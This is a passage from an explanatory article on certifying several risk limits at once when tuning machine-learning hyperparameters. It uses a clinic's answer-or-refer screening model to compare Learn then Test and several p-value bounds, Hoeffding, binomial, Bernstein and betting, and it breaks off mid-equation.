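# Controlling many risk constraints at once when calibrating machine-learning systems

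## What does it mean to certify several risk limits at once?

A trained machine-learning model usually has a few parameters that engineers can still change without retraining it. A classifier needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, a language model needs a sampling temperature (how varied its answers are), and an object detector needs a confidence level below which it discards a detection. Engineers normally try several values on held-out data and keep whichever performs best. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, call this best-effort tuning. It is good at improving average performance, but it does not quantify how often the chosen value will perform worse than it did on the held-out data.

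To certify several risk limits at once, an operator first sets the limits in advance, for instance on the error rate and on the share of cases sent to a human. A procedure then uses held-out data to find parameter values that satisfy all of the limits, with a small, known probability of being wrong.

### A model that answers or refers

Suppose a clinic uses a model to screen medical images for a disease. The model computes a score between 0 and 1 for each image. It outputs "clear" if the score is below a lower threshold and "disease" if the score is above an upper threshold. Images with scores in between go to a doctor. The clinic will accept wrong answers in at most 10% of cases and referrals in at most 20%.

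A setting, λ, is one choice of the two thresholds, so a clinic that tries 30 pairs of thresholds has K = 30 settings. A loss is a number that scores one kind of failure on one example, and the clinic needs two. The error loss is 1 if the model answers incorrectly and 0 otherwise. The referral loss is 1 if the model refers the case and 0 otherwise. A risk is the average of a loss over the distribution that the cases come from, so R_1(λ) is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer on a random case under setting λ, and R_2(λ) is the probability that it refers the case. A risk cannot be observed directly. The limit α_l is the largest risk R_l that the user accepts. The clinic has m = 2 limits, α_1 = 0.10 and α_2 = 0.20.

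R_1 counts wrong answers as a share of all cases, including the referred ones. A setting exactly on both limits answers 80 cases in 100 and gets 10 of them wrong, so its error rate among answered cases is 12.5%. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the most general method for certifying settings, controls the rate among answered cases in its own answer-or-abstain example. Both rates are sensible, but the user has to know which one the limit refers to.

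Either limit would be easy to meet alone, because referring every image means the model makes no errors, and referring none leaves the doctors no images to review. Moving the thresholds apart lowers R_1 and raises R_2, so a setting that meets both limits, if one exists, lies somewhere between these extremes. The clinic has to find it using calibration data, which consists of n labelled examples that were not used in training and come from the same distribution as future patients. A setting's average loss on these examples is called its score, and it estimates the setting's risk.

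### Why a good score is not enough

Suppose a setting has a true error rate of 11%, one point over the limit. The number of wrong answers on 1,000 calibration cases then follows a binomial distribution with mean 110 and standard deviation 9.9. The probability of 100 errors or fewer, which gives a score of 10% or better, is 0.17, so about one such setting in six passes. That probability drops to roughly 3% at a true error rate of 12% and is nearly a half at 10.1%. Comparing the score with the limit therefore protects the clinic only against settings that exceed the limit by a clear margin, and the size of that margin depends on n.

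Searching makes this worse. Suppose the clinic tries ten settings, all with a true error rate of 11%, and for simplicity tests each on its own fresh 1,000 cases. The probability that at least one scores 10% or better is 1 − 0.83^10, about 84%, and the best of the ten scores averages about 9.5%. Since the settings are equally bad, the search just favours the one whose sample made it look best, which statisticians call selection bias. The lower that setting's score, the more of it is likely to be luck.

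In practice, all ten settings are scored on the same calibration data, so their chance errors are correlated. Two pairs of thresholds that differ in the third decimal place produce the same output on almost every image. If the sample happens to contain few difficult images, both scores come out too low. In the extreme case of ten identical settings, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is 17%, the same as for a single setting. Real searches usually fall between identical and independent settings, but exactly where is unknown, so the independence formula cannot serve as a correction. The correlation also means that good scores from ten neighbouring settings are much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations.

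Farzaneh and Simeone measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a simple classifier under twelve settings, which differed in how many image features the classifier kept and how strongly training penalised large weights. They set the error limit at 20% and randomly split the remaining data into calibration and evaluation sets 100 times. The setting with the lowest calibration error exceeded the limit on the evaluation data in 53% of the runs. With Learn then Test, at an allowed failure probability of 20%, this happened in 3%.

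The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary practice, since a rule that picks the lowest score does not take the limit into account and must always return a setting. The 53% figure also varies from case to case, because selection bias does harm when data are scarce and the competing settings have risks close to the limit. In one run with 10,000 calibration examples, which the monograph reports setting by setting, both rules choose the same setting, whose calibration error is 16.1%.

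If the clinic keeps back a second held-out set and opens it only after choosing a setting, testing that setting on it avoids the selection bias. The 17% remains, because a single setting can still do well on fresh data by luck. If the clinic gets a bad result on the second set and goes back for another setting, it is searching again, and the selection bias can return.

### The goal, stated exactly

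The clinic needs a rule that turns calibration data into a choice λ̂ such that

P( R_l(λ̂) ≤ α_l for every l = 1, …, m ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the calibration data. The risks are fixed functions of the setting, but the chosen setting λ̂ varies because a different thousand patients could have led to a different choice. The failure probability δ is the largest chance the user will accept of certifying a setting that breaks a limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value.

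With δ = 0.10 and α_1 = 0.10, the clinic has two 10% tolerances that are easy to confuse. α_1 allows up to one patient case in ten to get a wrong answer, even when calibration succeeds. δ is the allowed probability that the clinic draws a calibration sample that leads it to a setting that breaks a limit. If a thousand clinics each collected their own sample and ran the same procedure, we would expect at most a hundred to end up with such a setting, and no clinic could tell from its own data whether it was one of them.

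Because "for every l" is inside the probability, the guarantee is joint and therefore stronger than a separate bound for each limit. Farzaneh and Simeone stress that this guarantee does not make the chosen setting optimal, rule out failures, or imply that the system performs equally well under all conditions.

Learn then Test uses hypothesis testing to certify settings. For each setting λ_j, the null hypothesis is that the setting breaks at least one limit, meaning R_l(λ_j) > α_l for at least one l. The setting is certified only if the data provide enough evidence to reject this hypothesis. A setting that isn't certified may still meet every limit, but the clinic can't use it.

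The evidence comes as a p-value, a number computed from the data that, if the null hypothesis is true, falls at or below u with probability at most u, for any u between 0 and 1. Say a pair of thresholds gets a p-value of 0.02. A pair that breaks a limit would produce a number that small in at most 2% of calibration sets. (This is a different thing from a 2% probability that the pair breaks a limit, which would require some prior opinion about the pair.)

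Angelopoulos and colleagues start with a valid p-value for each of the K settings and a method that keeps the chance of even one false certification below δ. From these they obtain a set of certified settings. With probability at least 1 − δ, no setting in the set breaks any limit. This guarantee holds however a setting is chosen from the set, so the clinic can still optimise, for instance by taking the setting with the fewest referrals on the same calibration data.

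### No assumptions about the model, and sometimes no answer

Researchers call such guarantees distribution-free and finite-sample. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses "distribution-free" to cover both ideas, applying it to methods that are agnostic to the model, agnostic to the distribution of the data, and valid in finite samples. Because of the first two properties, the clinic needs no access to the network's internals and no theory of how its scores behave. Finite-sample validity means that the inequality holds at n = 50 as well as at n = 50,000. Many textbook methods offer only an asymptotic guarantee, which becomes accurate as n grows but gives no assurance at any particular n. Some statisticians also apply "distribution-free" to methods whose guarantees are asymptotic.

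The guarantees also assume that the calibration cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Some of the methods need only exchangeable examples, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that the training data need not meet these assumptions. The clinic may therefore buy a model trained in another country, as long as it calibrates the model on its own patients.

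The procedure must be allowed to return no thresholds, because its guarantee has to hold for every model, however poor. Suppose the screening model guesses and gets half of its answers wrong. To keep wrong answers within 10% of cases, it can answer at most 20% of them and must refer at least 80%. No pair of thresholds meets both limits, so a procedure that always returned a pair would fail every time. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow for this in their theorem by defining the largest risk in an empty set of settings as minus infinity, so an empty result never counts as a broken limit.

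With a single limit, there is often a safe setting to fall back on. Bates and colleagues assume that some setting has zero risk, which for the clinic's error limit would mean referring everyone. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses the most cautious setting when no other passes. With two opposed limits there is no such setting, because the safest one for errors is the worst for referrals.

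An empty result can also mean that there are too few data. Twenty cases with no errors are not enough to certify a 10% error limit at δ = 0.10, because a setting with an error rate just above 10% would produce no errors in twenty cases about 12% of the time, which is more often than δ allows. A user who receives no setting cannot directly tell which explanation applies. Validity alone is a poor basis for choosing a method, because a procedure that never certified anything would satisfy the inequality. The better of two valid methods is the one with more power, the probability of certifying a setting that does meet its limits.

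### Where the methods come from

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) traces guarantees of this form to a 1941 paper by the statistician S. S. Wilks. Wilks sorted a sample from a continuous population and used two of the sorted values as the ends of an interval. The share of the population inside the interval varies from sample to sample, but the distribution of that share depends only on the ranks of the two values, not on the population's distribution. With 64 observations, for example, the interval from the smallest to the largest contains at least 90% of the population with probability 99%. The 90% corresponds to 1 − α in the clinic example, and the 99% to 1 − δ. Statisticians call such an interval a tolerance region. Abraham Wald extended the construction to several variables in 1943, and John Tukey extended it to regions of any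 shape in 1947.

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. For each new example, it produces a set of possible labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. That probability averages over both the calibration data and the new example, so the guarantee holds in expectation, with no separate δ for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration set. In 2002 Vovk and others added the split version, which trains the model once and calibrates it on separate data, and the later methods do the same. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) notes that classical tolerance regions are a special case of conformal predictors.

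Tolerance regions and conformal prediction both count one kind of failure, a region or set that misses the true value. Bates and colleagues kept the high-probability guarantee of tolerance regions and extended it to other losses. In their example, the loss is 100 when a list of possible diagnoses omits a true diagnosis of stroke, and 0.1 when it omits a true diagnosis of "normal". Their proof requires a single parameter and a monotone loss, meaning one that never increases as the parameter grows and the list gets longer.

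Learn then Test, which first appeared later in 2021, dropped both requirements. Because it tests settings one at a time, it can handle a λ with several coordinates, a risk that both rises and falls as λ changes, and several limits at once. The clinic needs this flexibility because it has two thresholds and two competing limits.

Conformal risk control followed in 2022 and returned to a guarantee in expectation, which is that the loss on a new example, averaged over both examples and calibration sets, is at most α. It covers any bounded monotone loss. When the loss only records whether the true label was missed, the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also explains. The guarantee depends on monotonicity. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a non-monotone loss for which their algorithm's expected loss is arbitrarily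 close to the worst possible value, and researchers were still working on the non-monotone case in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026).

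## How does a statistical test certify one setting against one limit?

With a single limit α, Learn then Test assigns each setting λ the null hypothesis R(λ) > α, so every setting counts as unsafe until the calibration data show otherwise.

The null hypothesis is R(λ) > α, so the clinic assumes that a setting exceeds its limit unless the data show otherwise. With too little data, the clinic certifies nothing, which is safer than certifying settings by default. If it instead assumed that a setting met its limit and discarded it only when the data showed otherwise, nearly every pair of thresholds would survive a test on ten calibration cases.

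The guarantee covers only false certifications. A test can also fail to certify a setting that meets the limit. How often this happens depends on n, the distance between the true risk and the limit, and, to a surprisingly large degree, the formula that turns the data into a p-value.

### The procedure in outline

The full method of Angelopoulos and colleagues has four steps:

1. Fix a grid of K settings before looking at the calibration data.
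2. Convert each setting's score on the calibration data, R̂(λ), into a p-value.
3. Correct for having tested K settings at once. The settings that pass form the certified set.
4. Deploy any setting from the certified set.

Because the model stays fixed, the clinic runs it once on each calibration image and computes the losses for every pair of thresholds from the stored outputs. A fine grid therefore takes little computing. In an image-labelling example, Angelopoulos and colleagues test 1,001 thresholds on 4,000 images.

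A single setting needs no correction. The clinic certifies it if its p-value is at most δ, so everything depends on step 2.

### Deriving a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose one pair of thresholds gives 60 wrong answers on 1,000 calibration cases, so its score is R̂ = 0.06. The limit is α = 0.10. The clinic needs to know how often a setting with a true risk above 10% would score 6% or lower by chance.

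An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 bounds this probability for any independent losses between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. Let L_i be the loss on case i, and let t be a positive number. The score falls at least t below the true risk R exactly when the sum of the differences R − L_i is at least nt. For any s > 0, that is the same event as

exp( s Σ(R − L_i) ) ≥ exp(snt).

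Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches a value c with probability at most its mean divided by c. The cases are independent, so the mean of the left-hand side is a product of n separate means. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each of these by exp(s²/8), for any loss between 0 and 1. Together these facts give

P( R̂ ≤ R − t ) ≤ exp( ns²/8 − snt ).

This holds for every positive s, so we can pick the value that minimizes the right-hand side. That value is s = 4t, and the bound becomes exp(−2nt²).

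The p-value comes from putting the observed gap between the limit and the score in place of t:

p = exp( −2n(α − R̂)² ) if R̂ < α, and p = 1 otherwise.

Farzaneh and Simeone prove that this is a valid p-value. p is at most u only if the score is at least √(ln(1/u)/(2n)) below α. If the null hypothesis is true, R is above α, so the score is even further below R. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the score falls that far below R with probability at most u, as the definition of a p-value requires.

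For the clinic, p = exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.04²) = exp(−3.2), or about 0.041. This is below δ = 0.10, so the clinic certifies the setting.

At δ = 0.10 and n = 1,000, the test passes any setting whose score is at least 0.034 below the limit, which here means 66 wrong answers or fewer. Bates and colleagues instead add the 0.034 to the score to get an upper confidence bound on the risk, which is 9.4% for 60 wrong answers. Testing at level δ always gives the same decision as checking whether the upper bound is below α.

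### Exact binomial and Hoeffding–Bentkus p-values

Hoeffding's formula uses only the range of the loss, so it has to allow for the most variable loss between 0 and 1, which takes each extreme value half the time and has a variance of 0.25. A loss that equals 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise has a variance of only 0.09, so its average is much more stable than the formula allows for.

For the clinic's error loss, which is always 0 or 1, there is no need for an inequality at all. The number of wrong answers, S, follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and R. The null hypothesis covers every risk above α, but a low count becomes less likely as the risk rises, so the worst case is a risk exactly at the limit. The exact p-value is the probability of S or fewer errors in that case:

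p = P( Binomial(n, α) ≤ S ).

With S = 60, n = 1,000 and α = 0.10, this is about 0.0000044, roughly nine thousand times smaller than Hoeffding's value from the same data.

Many useful losses are not binary. A model that outlines tumours might have a loss equal to the share of the tumour it missed, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The binomial formula does not apply to such a loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which Bates and colleagues had put together for their prediction sets from two stronger inequalities:

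p = min{ exp( −n h(min(R̂, α), α) ), e · P( Binomial(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉ ) },

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The first term is a tighter version of Hoeffding's inequality, from the same 1963 paper, and it is never larger than the simple version. The second term comes from a result by Vidmantas Bentkus, who showed that the binomial is the worst case among all losses between 0 and 1, up to a factor of e ≈ 2.72. For the clinic's data the terms are 0.000036 and 0.000012, and the p-value is the smaller one.

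Taking the smaller of two p-values normally makes a test invalid, because either one could be small by chance. It is valid here because both terms are upper bounds on the same probability, the chance that R̂ falls as low as it did, and the smaller of two correct upper bounds is still a correct upper bound.

Losses on another scale need rescaling first. If the worst possible loss is 100, the user divides both the losses and the limit by 100.

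The table below compares the three formulas on the clinic's problem, with 1,000 cases and a 10% limit. The last column divides δ by 30, the crudest way to allow for a search over 30 settings.

| p-value | Valid for independent losses that are | Value for 60 errors | Most errors that pass at δ = 0.10 | Most errors that pass at δ = 0.10/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | between 0 and 1 | 0.041 | 66 | 46 |
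| Hoeffding–Bentkus | between 0 and 1 | 0.000012 | 82 | 71 |
| Exact binomial | 0 or 1 only | 0.0000044 | 87 | 74 |

A clinic that tests 30 settings with the exact binomial can certify one with 74 errors, while a clinic that tests a single setting with Hoeffding's formula can certify it only if it has 66 or fewer. Hoeffding's loose p-value therefore reduces the number of errors allowed by more than the correction for 30 settings does.

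Hoeffding's test also has less power than the exact binomial test. If a pair of thresholds has a true error rate of 7%, comfortably within the limit, Hoeffding's test certifies it for about a third of possible calibration samples, and the binomial test for 98%. After dividing δ by 30, the binomial test still certifies it for about 72% of samples. To get a p-value as small as 0.0000044 from Hoeffding's formula at the same 6% score, the clinic would have to label about 3,900 cases instead of 1,000.

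Small samples show the same pattern. If the model makes no errors at all, the binomial p-value is (1 − α)^n, and 22 cases are enough to certify a 10% limit at δ = 0.10. Hoeffding's formula requires 116. (The tighter version of Hoeffding's inequality also equals (1 − α)^n when there are no errors, so Hoeffding–Bentkus needs only 22 cases as well.)

Hoeffding's p-value is still valid, and it is easy to derive and compute by hand. Bates and colleagues present it only as an illustration. For a binary loss, they advise always using the exact binomial result.

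### Using the variance of the loss

The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value depends on the data only through the average loss, so it wastes information when the losses are similar. If the tumour model misses between 5% and 15% of the tumour on almost every image, a few hundred images are enough to estimate the average loss very precisely. In the extreme case that Bates and colleagues mention, the loss has zero variance, so the loss on every image equals the risk.

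Bernstein's inequality takes the variance σ² into account. Farzaneh and Simeone turn it into the p-value

p = exp( −nΔ² / (2σ² + 2Δ/3) ), where Δ = α − R̂ when R̂ is below α, and 0 otherwise.

The variance σ² is unknown, so Farzaneh and Simeone suggest replacing it with its largest possible value, 1/4. The result is slightly worse than Hoeffding's bound, although they describe it as a refinement. Its denominator is 1/2 + 2Δ/3, whereas Hoeffding's formula amounts to a denominator of 1/2. On the clinic's data, the p-value rises from 0.041 with Hoeffding's bound to 0.048.

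Estimating the variance from the calibration data is more useful, but the estimate has its own error, so simply inserting it into Bernstein's formula does not give a finite-sample guarantee. The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil (2009) pays for that error with larger constants. Its upper bound on the risk is

R̂ + σ̂ √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the losses in the sample. Suppose the tumour model's losses have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 1,000 images, δ = 0.10 and a 10% limit, this bound certifies scores up to 8.9%, against 8.2% for Hoeffding–Bentkus and 6.6% for Hoeffding. On the clinic's binary errors the order changes. Empirical Bernstein passes at most 72 errors, fewer than Hoeffding–Bentkus, because the loss is more variable and the last term of the bound takes up 0.7 percentage points on its own.

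Betting gives a sharper way to adapt to the variance. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that the loss will be below α. After case i, the gambler's capital is multiplied by 1 + ν_i(α − L_i), where ν_i is a stake chosen using only the earlier cases. If the risk is really above α, the bets are unfavourable and the capital shrinks on average. The probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so we can certify the setting if the capital reaches 1/δ. The capital is an example of an e-value, an alternative measure of evidence. When the earlier losses varied little, the gambler can safely stake more, and the capital grows faster.

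Bates and colleagues adapted a betting bound by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas and compared it with the other bounds on simulated losses. They ran each simulation a million times, with true mean losses of 0.1%, 1% and 10% and between 100 and 10,000 examples per run. The betting bound was the tightest finite-sample bound for every non-binary distribution they tried, and about as tight as Hoeffding–Bentkus for binary losses. They recommend it for all bounded, non-binary losses.

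Hoeffding's test is itself a betting strategy, and a rather poor one, because it fixes the size of the bet at the start. *STaR-Bets* (2025) recalculates each bet based on how far the capital still is from 1/δ and how many examples remain. The resulting version of Hoeffding's test is provably never worse than the original, so even a user who likes the simplicity of Hoeffding's assumptions has little reason to settle for the original test's power.

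The choice of test can affect how many configurations are certified. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open-weight language models on extracting names, filling in structured records, answering questions and classifying text, and let each model decline to answer when its confidence was low. At limits below 20%, a Hoeffding bound certified 51 of 716 configurations, an empirical Bernstein bound certified 72 and a betting test certified 80.

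The comparison probably overstates the gain from modelling the variance, because Kotte's baseline is the simple Hoeffding bound, with a slightly larger constant than the one derived above. Hoeffding–Bentkus would have been tighter. In the question-answering and classification tasks the loss is 0 or 1, so an exact binomial test was also possible.

Kotte also found that at looser limits the Hoeffding bound could beat the empirical Bernstein bound. This makes sense for a binary loss, whose variance grows as the error rate approaches one half. At δ = 0.10, with fewer than 35 examples, Kotte's Bernstein bound is looser than the Hoeffding bound whatever the variance.

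The user has to choose one of these formulas before seeing the calibration results. If the user computes a binomial, a Bernstein and a betting p-value and keeps the smallest, the result is not guaranteed to be valid.

### Errors among the answered cases

If the clinic sets its limit on the error rate among answered cases instead of all cases, the risk becomes

R(λ) = P( wrong | answered ).

Angelopoulos and colleagues control this risk by discarding the calibration cases that the model declines under setting λ and testing on the rest. If n(λ) cases remain, the p-value is the exact binomial tail with n(λ) in place of n. This works because the decision to answer depends on the image and not on the true label. The answered calibration cases are therefore independent draws from the distribution of answered cases, over which this risk is defined.

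Suppose the 60 wrong answers came from 800 answered cases, with 200 referred. The score is now 7.5% instead of 6%, and the sample is a fifth smaller. The binomial p-value against a 10% limit rises from 0.0000044 to about 0.009. The clinic can still certify the setting at δ = 0.10, but with much less margin for a search over many settings.

Under this rule, each setting has its own sample size, and a very cautious setting may answer almost nothing. If it answers no cases, the score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. To avoid such results, Angelopoulos and colleagues exclude any threshold that leaves fewer than 25 answered cases. Kotte uses a minimum of 20. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the rule to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 5,000 calibration images and a 15% limit on the error rate among answered images.

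These minimums are practical choices. The exact binomial p-value is valid for any positive number of answered cases, but a tiny subset has little chance of passing. Excluding settings with too few answered cases does not weaken the guarantee, because the count depends on the model's confidence, not on whether its answers were correct.

No p-value, however sharp, can certify a setting that does not exist, and for this kind of risk there is a simple check. Let μ be the model's error rate if it answered everything. If μ is above α, the model has to decline at least a fraction

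(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all cases. To see why, suppose the model declines in the best possible way, so that every declined case is one it would have got wrong. If it answers a fraction q of cases with an error rate of at most α, then μ is at most αq + (1 − q), and rearranging gives the formula. Kotte applies it to a large language model that makes 24% errors when extracting names. To reach 10%, that model must decline at least 15.6% of its inputs.

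The clinic can use the formula before calibrating anything. With a 10% limit on errors among answered cases and a 20% limit on referrals, no pair of thresholds can meet both limits if the model's overall error rate is above 28%. In practice the cut-off is lower, because real models sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence and sometimes refer cases they would have got right.

### Losses with no upper limit

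Every finite-sample p-value above requires a loss with a known maximum, but some losses don't have one. For example, the clinic might want to limit the average cost of treatment after a wrong answer, and treating a few patients could cost an enormous amount.

Bates and colleagues show that in this situation no useful finite-sample upper bound on the average exists without further assumptions. Suppose the loss is one million with probability 1 in 100,000 and zero otherwise, so the true average is 10. In 99% of samples of 1,000 cases, every loss is zero, and the sample looks exactly like one from a system whose loss is always zero. A procedure that certified a limit of 5 after seeing 1,000 zeros would therefore be wrong 99% of the time on this distribution.

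Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a p-value based on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent losses with finite variance is approximately normal:

p = 1 − Φ( (α − R̂) / (σ̂/√n) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and σ̂ is the usual sample standard deviation. (The formula for σ̂ in their appendix has the division by n − 1 outside the square root, which is a misprint.) Its validity is only asymptotic.

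Because the clinic's errors are binary, we can check the normal approximation against the exact answer. For 60 errors in 1,000 cases, the normal formula gives a p-value of about 0.00000005. A setting exactly at the 10% limit would produce a p-value that small more than eighty times as often as the formula implies. This discrepancy would hardly matter at δ = 0.10, but it matters more when a correction for many settings requires a p-value far in the tail, where the approximation is worst.

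With unbounded losses, the errors can be severe even at ordinary levels. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, the normal approximation came close to its nominal reliability for light-tailed losses, where extreme values are very rare, but fell far short for heavy-tailed ones. They also tested a bound based on an inequality by Pinelis and Utev, which reached its nominal reliability in both cases but was looser. That inequality requires an upper limit on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. They estimated this ratio from the data, so this version has no finite-sample guarantee either. They advise using the normal approximation when the losses are probably light-tailed and the sample is reasonably large, and the Pinelis–Utev bound otherwise.

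A user who needs a finite-sample guarantee can cap the loss, for instance by counting every treatment cost above £50,000 as £50,000. The bounded-loss p-values then apply, but the guarantee covers only the capped average, not any cost above the cap. A higher cap also weakens the test. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.10, Hoeffding's margin of 0.034 becomes about £1,700 per patient at this cap, and doubling the cap doubles the margin.

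## How is one setting tested against many limits?

With several limits, the clinic gets one p-value per limit for each pair of thresholds, but needs a single verdict on the pair. If the pair that gave 60 wrong answers in 1,000 calibration cases also referred 150 of those cases to a doctor, Hoeffding's formula gives a p-value of 0.041 for the 10% error limit and exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²) = exp(−5), or about 0.0067, for the 20% referral limit.

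The null hypothesis for the setting as a whole is that it breaks at least one limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues divide this claim into m narrower ones, R_l(λ) > α_l for l = 1, …, m. They compute an ordinary p-value p_l for each and use the largest as the p-value of the setting:

p = max( p_1, …, p_m ).

For the clinic's pair, p is 0.041, which is below δ = 0.10, so the clinic can certify the pair. The error limit alone determines p. If the pair had referred only 50 patients, the referral p-value would have been nearly zero, but p would still be 0.041.

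### Why the largest p-value is valid

*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-line proof of the rule. Suppose the setting breaks limit l, and let u be any number between 0 and 1.

1. The largest p-value can be u or less only if p_l is u or less.
2. Therefore P( p ≤ u ) ≤ P( p_l ≤ u ).
3. Since R_l is above α_l, the null hypothesis for limit l is true, and P( p_l ≤ u ) ≤ u because p_l is a valid p-value.

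If the setting breaks several limits, the argument works with any one of them.

The proof makes no assumption about how the p-values depend on each other. The clinic needs this because its errors and referrals come from the same 1,000 patients, and a patient the model refers cannot also get a wrong answer from it. The p-values can also come from different formulas and different numbers of cases. In one example, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate an image classifier that first screens out pictures unlike its training data and then gives a set of possible labels for the rest. They allow it to wrongly screen out at most 5% of ordinary pictures and to omit the true label for at most 1% of those it keeps. The p-value for the 5% limit uses every calibration picture, while the p-value for the 1% limit uses only the pictures that pass the screen.

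For e-values, where large numbers count as evidence, Farzaneh and Simeone take the smallest of the m values instead.

### Extra limits need no stricter level

The largest p-value is at most δ exactly when all m p-values are at most δ. So the rule is the same as testing each limit separately at the full level δ and certifying the setting only if every test passes.

Testing one setting against several limits requires no correction for the number of tests, because the setting must pass every test to be certified. If a setting breaks a limit, it can be certified only if it passes the test for that limit by chance, which happens with probability at most δ. The other tests can only block certification. The best-known correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of tests, but the clinic doesn't need it to keep the probability of certifying a bad setting at or below δ. With three limits, the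 correction would require each p-value to be at most 0.033, so the clinic's pair of thresholds would fail with its p-value of 0.041, even if the third limit were very easy to meet.

An extra limit still reduces power, because a good setting has one more test to pass and so may need more calibration data. But the clinic doesn't have to adjust δ.

Suppose the clinic adds a third limit that at most 2% of all cases may be missed diseases, where the model outputs "clear" for a patient who has the disease. Of the 60 wrong answers in the calibration data, 10 were missed diseases and 50 were false alarms.

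| Limit | Calibration result | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, at most 10% | 60 of 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.0000044 |
| Referrals, at most 20% | 150 of 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.000026 |
| Missed diseases, at most 2% | 10 of 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.010 |
| Largest of the first two | | 0.041 | 0.000026 |
| Largest of all three | | 0.82 | 0.010 |

The setting fails the third limit under Hoeffding's formula. The model missed half as many diseases as that limit allows, but the gap of one percentage point is too small for the formula to certify the setting. The setting does pass at δ = 0.10 with the exact binomial test.

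The choice of formula also changes which of the first two limits is decisive. Hoeffding's p-value is larger for errors, because the error score is four points below its limit and the referral score is five points below its own. The binomial p-value is larger for referrals, because a count near 20% varies more than a count near 10%. A clinic that relies on a loose formula could therefore relax the wrong limit.

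If the clinic lowers the third limit to 1.2%, the binomial p-value for missed diseases rises to about 0.35, and the clinic can't certify the setting with any formula from the table. The very strong evidence on errors and referrals doesn't help, because the rule never averages evidence across limits. A joint guarantee can't allow such averaging, since a low referral rate doesn't benefit patients whose disease the model misses.

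### The intersection–union test

Statisticians call this rule the intersection–union test. The null hypothesis is the union of m claims, any one of which would make the setting bad. The test rejects this hypothesis only when all m claims are rejected, so its rejection region is the intersection of the m individual rejection regions.

Berger (1980; journal version 1982), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed that buyers deciding whether to accept a product that must meet several standards test each one separately. His example is upholstery fabric, for which an American industry standard lists nine requirements, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, 15,000 cycles of surface abrasion, several grades of colourfastness and a flammability test. Some of the measurements are continuous, others are counts, and they are likely to be correlated. Berger points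 out that a realistic joint model of all nine would be very hard to write down, whereas a test for each one is easy. The same approach works for a machine-learning system with limits on its error rate, delay and share of tumour missed, which are also hard to model jointly.

Berger also proves that testing each standard at the full level uses all of the allowed error probability in the worst case. Under mild conditions, the probability of accepting a bad product comes arbitrarily close to the chosen level when one parameter barely fails its standard and all the others meet theirs very easily. The product then passes the other tests almost every time, so the outcome depends on the test of the standard it fails. The result covers standards that set only a minimum or only a maximum, such as the clinic's, but it can fail when a value must stay within a range.

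A correction is necessary when any one success is enough. Suppose the clinic were willing to deploy a setting that met at least one of ten limits. The null hypothesis would be that the setting breaks all ten, and the clinic would look at the smallest p-value. With ten independent tests at 10%, a setting that barely broke every limit would pass at least one test with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The Purdue University lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* build the familiar two-sided t-test from two one-sided tests. Either can reject the claimed average, so an overall level of 5% leaves 2.5% for each. When the clinic searches over K settings, it will deploy any one that passes, so it has to correct for the number of settings but not for the number of limits.

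The two kinds of test can rank the same evidence in opposite orders. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) compares two imaginary sets of five studies. In the first set, one p-value is 10^−200 and the other four are between 0.4 and 0.7. In the second, all five are between 10^−10 and 10^−6. Standard methods for pooling studies, which test only whether there is an effect somewhere, rank the first set as stronger evidence. A test based on the largest p-value ranks the second set as stronger, because its largest p-value is 0.000001, compared with 0.7 in the first. For a clinic with five limits, the first set would describe a setting with very strong evidence that it meets one limit and weak evidence that it meets the other four.

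### Limits for classes and groups

Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that a limit on the average over all patients can be met even if all the errors fall on one class or group. The clinic might therefore require that at most 10% of patients who have the disease get the output "clear". This is a limit on a conditional risk, E[ L | Y = y ] ≤ α, where Y is the true label and y is one of its values. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues rewrite this limit as one on an ordinary average, so that the usual p-values apply.

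By the definition of a conditional mean,

E[ L | Y = y ] = E[ L · 1{Y = y} ] / P( Y = y ),

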